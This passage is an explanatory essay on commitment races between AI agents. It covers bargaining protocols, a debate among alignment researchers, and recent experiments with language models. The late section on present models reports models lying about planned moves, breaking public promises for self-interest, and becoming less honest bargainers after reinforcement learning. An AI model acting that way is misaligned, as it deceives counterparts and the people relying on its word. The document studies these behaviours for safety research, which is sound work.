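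The center plans to test whether current AI systems recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, overlook such improvements where they would clearly help, or misunderstand what they are. It would also test for overconfidence about unsettled questions and for commitments made without using the available time to learn about alternatives. The tests would begin with conversations and then move to negotiations between AI agents, including simulated diplomacy. The center also wants to find out whether simple measures help, such as giving a system reading material on the subject.

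Such tests can show whether a particular system makes a clear mistake in a particular setting and whether reading material corrects it. They are much weaker evidence about future conflicts. The center expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and doesn't know how well the results will apply to later systems. A system that passes might still face an opponent with no incentive to cooperate. Training based on the results could also do harm, for instance by making AIs too slow to make the commitments that safe Pareto improvements require.

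All of this requires that parties can make and verify fairly complex commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach, in which parties promise only what others can later observe, such as disarming. This would suit parties that can't read each other's reasoning, but checking afterwards helps only if breaking the promise carries a penalty.

### A delay before commitments bind

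If Alice and Bob throw out their steering wheels at almost the same moment, a little more time would let one of them take it back. A protocol called Boomerang builds in that time. The parties register their commitments with some trusted system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. The main rules are these:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as one minute.
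2. Before the delay ends, the party files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. The seal comes off only after the deadline.
3. A decision may depend on another party's decision only if the other party committed earlier.

Suppose Alice registers "I dare" one second into the game and Bob registers the same a second later, before he has seen hers. During the next minute, both learn that she was first. Bob files a decision to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment. She keeps it, so he swerves. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets −1, instead of −10 each. An optional fourth rule lets an earlier party make its decision depend on a later party's, so the two can replace a hasty result with something better for both.

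The rules don't force Bob to give way. He could file an unconditional decision to dare, hoping that Alice will foresee it and withdraw. If she would otherwise keep her commitment, he should try this only if he is more than 90% sure that it will make her withdraw. His decision is sealed, so he will seldom have reason to be that sure unless she is very good at predicting him. The delay therefore makes a crash less likely, even if the drivers don't share a prior, because the record makes it obvious to both of them who should yield.

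Several of the rules exist to prevent new races. If parties could end the delay early, each would hurry to do so. If they could reveal their decisions before the deadline, each would hurry to reveal that it was standing firm, so under the rules anyone who learns of a decision early can cancel the commitment. A party might also file its sealed decision at once to signal that it doesn't intend to withdraw, so there must be a minimum wait before filing. Under the fourth rule, parties could hold out for better terms until the last moment, so offers need a deadline.

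Some loopholes remain. A party could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable go-between to file it, so that others believe the announcement even though nobody else can prove it. A driver who expects many more games might dare even after coming second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The proposal offers no firm solution to either problem. It aims only to leave a single race at the start, to register first, so that speed doesn't matter after that.

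The greatest difficulty is getting everyone to use the protocol. A party that can bind itself immediately and publicly elsewhere has no need to wait a minute. The protocol would have to be so widely accepted that commitments made outside it carried less weight or were penalized. Parties are more likely to agree to this before they know who will be fastest, since a party that knows it is fastest will want to keep that advantage.

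A delay also does little about a race in logical time. The system can record when Bob registers a commitment, but not when his way of reasoning committed him to never withdrawing. If Alice works out that his program will dare regardless of the record, she will withdraw even though she registered first.

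## Whether more capable agents would avoid commitment races

If agents stopped getting into commitment races as they became more capable, they would have less need for delays, barriers and fallbacks. Whether they would stop is disputed, mainly in the case of advanced AI systems, which may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. Yudkowsky thinks agents who deserve to be called rational won't get caught in such races. Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni also expect capable agents to avoid disaster in most cases, but they think the arguments for confidence are weak. Soto is more pessimistic than all three.

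### The case for avoidance

Yudkowsky holds that a rational agent isn't harmed by what it learns, including what it learns about an opponent's commitments. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he argued that races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Suppose he and another player are dividing $10, and she demands $6 when he thinks $5 is fair. He would refuse just often enough to make the demand unprofitable, as Bob could with Alice, and committing earlier wouldn't help her.

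Yudkowsky also finds Kokotajlo's account of commitment races absurd. If it were right, the player who moved first in logical time would get $9 and the other $1, and the winner might be the one with less computing power, because it stopped thinking sooner. Yudkowsky once doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and looking for a way out led him to a new decision theory. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races.

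Such a suspicion is a reason to look for a solution, but it doesn't show that one exists. Dai answered that he had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and that everyone who worked on it seemed to get stuck in roughly the same place. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

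Another argument is that more capable agents would foresee which commitments would turn out badly. Anyone can see what went wrong with Kokotajlo's two AIs, which went to war over different standards of fairness, so a cleverer agent should be able to see it in advance and choose a better commitment. One commenter suggested that the agent promise to resist bullying but include a clause for cases it hadn't thought of. Another pointed out that people can break their oaths, so an agent that can't break its commitments has more to lose from a bad one and should be slower to commit.

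The philosopher Derek Parfit described a defensive commitment of this sort in 1984. He imagined people who can't deceive one another and never knowingly act against their own interests. If one of them becomes someone who always carries out threats, he can enslave the rest. Their best protection is to become people who always ignore threats, since nobody gains by threatening a person known to do that. In Parfit's story, however, the slave-owner, who has a bomb, briefly forgets that his former slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave ignores him, and both die. The defence works only if the other side takes it into account, which an opponent who committed before learning of it can't do.

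### Commitments made too young

Kokotajlo had anticipated the argument from foresight. He replies that an agent has an incentive to commit before it has grown wise. An agent that would choose an excellent commitment after a year of reflection may bind itself in the first hour. At that point it may know less than people do now in some important respects, and even a wiser agent may make a mistake that nobody has foreseen.

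The same pressure applies to drafting a careful commitment with exceptions, because thinking of the right exceptions takes time. While the agent is listing them, it may also work out that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and decide to make an exception for that opponent. It would then give in to the agents it was trying to guard against.

Kokotajlo also considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that people can't make binding commitments at will, while an AI might be able to by editing its code, and other AIs might be able to verify the change. Some AIs could also be harder to retaliate against, and an AI that doesn't expect to meet many powerful agents has less reason to protect its reputation.

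Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly optimistic, though he still considers the risk unacceptably high. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and he doubts that agents start out that way unless someone builds them to. People have inherited habits of resisting exploitation, and AIs may pick up similar ones. An agent that understands commitment races has reason to keep those habits, and once many agents have them, bullying mostly leads to damaging fights. If AIs are about as good at this as people, he expects them to talk, squabble, perhaps sometimes fight, and eventually form a stable society.

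Dai thought this too hopeful because people often give in to threats and governments often negotiate with terrorists, so AIs that learn from people or defer to them may be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. That is reasonable for societies with a government, but it is little reassurance about the first powerful AIs to bargain with one another, since there may be no stronger authority to suppress threats between them.

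### A task that grows with the agent

Soto accepts the common assumption that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will manage whatever seems impossible to us, but only as a rule of thumb for tasks of fixed difficulty. Beating a human at Go doesn't get harder as the AI improves, but beating a copy of itself does. He thinks reaching an agreement that wastes nothing is more like playing the copy. As all the agents become more capable, they find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick one another out of a little more.

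The game of Chicken shows how greater skill at prediction can strengthen the incentive to commit. Against a driver who tries to predict her policy, Alice does better by daring only if he predicts it correctly at least about 91% of the time. His improving from 80% to 95% accuracy would therefore make her switch from giving way to daring. If she has improved too, and he reasons about her in the same way, both may dare.

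But the comparison with Go is imperfect, because in Go whatever one player wins the other loses, so two equal players can't both do well however clever they are. Two bargainers can both gain by avoiding a fight, and greater skill may help them do so. Soto acknowledges that the ability to coordinate might grow much faster than the ability to exploit, but he argues that this is a further assumption, which doesn't follow from the general power of superintelligence.

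Soto's conclusion covers four claims: most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness; this degree will be high; they will all be able to trade, without communicating, from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance; and those that interact directly will easily reach efficient agreements from the outset, without falling into commitment races. He writes that these certainly don't look "very likely (> 80%)", and that from his own perspective he would even call them "unlikely (< 50%)". He gives no separate figure for each, though he says in the comments that the last might be among the most likely. These numbers are not estimates of how often superintelligences will fight, because an agreement can be difficult but still possible, and Soto also thinks it highly probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

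Yudkowsky denied that superintelligences would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He would refuse every offer below $9 from an opponent that did, so no level of sophistication would help it. Soto replied that refusing hurts both the opponent and the agent that refuses, which loses the money it could have had. He argued that wanting a policy that never rewards such opponents is a view about fairness, and he saw no reason why most superintelligences must share it.

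### Knowing how to decide but not what to demand

DiGiovanni's 2023 essay distinguishes two kinds of problem that people often call "cooperation". In a collective action problem, the agents agree on which outcome they want and need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes would be better than conflict, but the agents disagree about which to choose. More capable agents may well solve the first kind, since programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Solving the first kind is only weak evidence that they can solve the second, and skill at single-agent problems is even weaker evidence.

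Even the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem once players can make complicated commitments. With the payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and mutual defection 2. One player might use a program that insists on a weighted coin toss, with a 49% chance that it defects while the other cooperates and a 51% chance that both cooperate. That player would then expect 3.49 and the other 2.02. The second player still does better by accepting than by letting both defect, so the players can know that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection without knowing which deal to insist on.

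A shared decision theory doesn't settle this either, as DiGiovanni argued about drivers who think alike. He adds that agents can bargain over high stakes without being extremely capable. Even if the best bargaining methods eventually converge, two AIs could gain enough power to harm each other well before then.

DiGiovanni illustrates the difficulty with a proposal by Yudkowsky. Each agent starts by offering the outcome it thinks is fair. If the other refuses, it makes a counteroffer that is worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other agent, and continues until the two sets of offers meet. The resulting deal wastes some value but is better than a fight, and neither side gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Clippy, which isn't much afraid of conflict and is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down if they don't use this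 procedure. Clippy declines to take part because it expects Friendly to demand more once a costly fight is ruled out. Safe Pareto improvements face the same moral hazard.

In the later essay *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni asks why two AIs that can make fully credible conditional commitments would ever make incompatible demands. Bob could avoid a clash by looking up Alice's program on a trusted server before he chooses his own. But her program may demand more if he has looked. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and her program demands 70 in that case. If he looks, he gets 30. If he doesn't look and demands 50, he gets 50 as long as her program then accepts an equal split, and nothing if it demands 70 regardless. He therefore expects to get more by not looking if he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that her program would accept the equal split.

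Bob could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. Alice then has a reason to write a program that demands more from any program that does this. (Safe Pareto improvements can avoid this problem by offering a fallback only to programs that don't raise their demands.) Otherwise, Bob can only hope that he and Alice reason so similarly that their demands will match without either looking at the other's.

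DiGiovanni doubts that even very capable agents would have accurate beliefs about each other. Alice's evidence about Bob comes from earlier dealings that probably had lower stakes, and Bob has kept revising his view of other agents since then. Introspection helps Alice only if Bob reasons much as she does. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, whose members can predict one another well but can't predict outsiders. This is a persuasive objection to the claim that coordination is guaranteed, which is all DiGiovanni intends, as he explicitly rejects the claim that conflict is inevitable.

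### An easy solution and its flaw

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes that agents are short of time. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It concerns agents so far apart that they can learn of each other's commitments only by simulating each other. An agent loses its advantage when it simulates its opponent, or when its own reasoning becomes too long for the opponent to simulate. Until then, it can think as long as it likes about fairness, threats and game theory. It should therefore reflect carefully and commit before simulating its opponent. Kokotajlo had similarly suggested that an agent keep reasoning but put off thinking about what hostile agents might do.

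Both sides still commit blindly, so their demands may overlap. The post's remedy is a punishment that grows with the overlap. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with *x*, then

*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. They lose 6% of the pie between them instead of going to war.

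The extra half-point of punishment is meant to deter bluffing. Without it, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, because its opponent could at worst cut it down to 49%. If both agents use the full rule and one claims 70% while the other claims 51%, the first ends with 28% and the second with 9%. The rule punishes large mistakes much more heavily. When both claim 60%, each ends with 20%, and when both claim two-thirds, nothing is left. The rule limits the damage between agents that already nearly agree on what share is fair, but it can't produce that agreement.

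On 13 April the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The main worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent too accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw concerns what the post calls a rock with an ultimatum, an agent that has made itself impossible to negotiate with. The post had argued that capable agents needn't worry about rocks, because a rock is either too stupid to have any power or the creation of a cleverer agent, who should be punished instead. But suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment and will yield to a rock that became one before realizing that the agent would make this exception. The exception improves the agent's results against such rocks, and it can't encourage anyone to become one, because it excludes anyone it influenced. So each agent seems to have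 reason to add it. But if they all do, becoming a rock without thinking about the consequences is a winning strategy after all, and the commitment race returns.

This is a serious problem for the proposal because the exception looks sensible. It matches the case in which Alice can safely give way to a driver whose type was fixed before he could take her into account. A commenter argued that refusing can still be worthwhile, because even a simple agent's decision to become a rock may depend on a rough idea of how others treat rocks. If most rocks used to be greedy decision makers, others will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be the better account, but was less certain than before that races end fairly. The original solution's claim that a small overlap needn't become a disaster survives.

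### What selection would favour

Even if reasoning doesn't lead agents to the same policy, competition might remove agents with dangerous policies. Soto compares an agent that commits based on its prior to a gambler who maximizes expected wealth. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can repeatedly bet at even money with a 60% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, about $619 after ten bets. But this average comes from a 0.6% chance of having $102,400, and otherwise the gambler loses everything. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, stakes 20% each time. With six wins and four losses, she has about $122. After many bets, nearly all the surviving gamblers will be those who follow the Kelly rule.

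In the same way, agents that always dare may do very well until they meet each other, while agents that respond to what they see avoid the crash. But the comparison leaves out exploitation. An agent that always gives way survives every meeting but may gradually lose its resources to agents that don't give way.

The game of Chicken allows a rough estimate of how the two pressures balance. Suppose some agents in a population are visibly committed to daring, while the rest swerve both when they meet a committed agent and when they meet each other. Suppose also that whichever kind has the higher average payoff becomes more common.

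| Share of committed agents | Average payoff of committed agents | Average payoff of agents that give way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.10 | −0.51 |
| 1/19, or about 5.3% | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 20% | −2.00 | −0.60 |

Committed agents spread while they are rare and decline once they are common, so the population settles with about one in 19 agents committed, as in the earlier equilibrium. Selection then makes crashes rare, but it doesn't eliminate either kind of agent. It also works only over many meetings that resemble the ones that matter, so it can't protect two AIs that only ever have one serious dispute.

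Soto doesn't know which pressure would be stronger, whether in AI training, among agents on Earth or between distant civilisations. He thinks a superintelligence's decision theory might be largely an accident of how it was trained. Another commenter doubted that it would make much difference, arguing that intelligence and resources matter more than an advantage in negotiation. Kokotajlo agreed that they are important in general, but replied that agents able to make commitments would still have reason to make them too early.

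A more specific hope is that selection will favour agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Such an agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem and gets the million, whereas an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both and usually gets $1,000. DiGiovanni replies in a 2023 essay that an agent that follows causal decision theory can commit itself to taking one box before the predictor examines it. Selection therefore rewards being *seen* to be committed, which doesn't imply that an agent will moderate its demands towards an opponent that can't see what it has decided. He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, some common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can settle only on policies that take both boxes.

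### How present language models behave

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested premises of this dispute, such as whether AI systems converge in how they reason or understand commitments in the same way, rather than the race itself. Language models seem to agree about Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes research from December 2024 by Caspar Oesterheld and others, in which models were more likely to take one box if they had higher general test scores or understood decision theory better. In a June 2025 test, every model took one box, and the title of the 2026 post makes the same claim about newer models. This is some evidence of convergence, but Newcomb's predictor wants nothing for itself, so the agreement doesn't show what two models would demand from each other.

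Training can also change the tendency. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi, a language model, favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning in Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. This fits DiGiovanni's doubt that selection favours alternatives to causal decision theory, though it concerns one model and one kind of game.

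*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined why models cooperate with copies of themselves. In controlled experiments, cooperation depended on whether a model inferred that the other player's choice would match its own. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. The same kind of reasoning should lead two similar drivers in a game of Chicken to swerve.

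In the same experiments, families of models differed greatly and reacted in opposite ways to identical instructions to be "rational". This is evidence against the idea that capable systems already share a decision procedure, and the pattern looks rather like DiGiovanni's clusters. After observing a model in only five to ten scenarios, the researchers could forecast its behaviour in new ones with an average R² of 0.51, which means the forecasts explained about half of the variation. Such forecasts are useful for testing a system before its release, but Alice would need far more accurate ones to dare safely.

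Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, discusses interactions in which agents influence one another without communicating. A commenter on the note warns that a model may lean towards cooperating because it expects other models to reason as it does, even though it can't tell whether they will. Others could then exploit it, and the commenter mentions some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. If so, being willing to cooperate with similar agents is of limited use to a model that can't recognise them.

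Two studies tested whether models do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games of ten rounds each, in groups of the same model and in mixed groups. In each round, a model planned privately, announced a move publicly, and then acted. When models departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to. Under the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of departures were planned. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another.

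The mixed groups matter more for commitment races. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, so some earned more than others from the first round, and the gaps lasted all ten rounds. The announcements weren't real commitments, since any model could ignore its own. But two systems that disagree about whether "I will dare" is a promise have a problem even if they agree about what is fair. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume a shared understanding between models from different companies.

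*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests whether models will break a promise. The researchers assigned each model an announcement in one of six one-shot games, showed it everyone's announcements, and let it choose its move in private with no penalty for deviating. The paper's full title states that frontier models "easily break public promises for self-interest". Because the models didn't choose their own promises, the experiment doesn't measure whether they would commit in order to influence someone. The results do suggest that a model's word alone won't bind it the way throwing away the steering wheel binds a driver in a game of Chicken.

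Code can bind a player more firmly. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models submit programs that read each other, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. A population of models that began with cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximizing aims also approached program equilibria. So models can already write conditional commitments, which several remedies require. But the players exchange code before the game starts, so none of them has to guess what another has already committed to.

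The evidence closest to the selection argument comes from training models to bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two language models negotiate by text, each lacking some of the relevant information. Reinforcement learning for a model's own payoff made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. Training both sides together led to an aggressive pattern of bargaining that favoured the seller and produced less total value than the untrained models had. These losses may owe more to deception than to commitment, but they are a reason not to expect agents to learn to coordinate just because each is learning to bargain.
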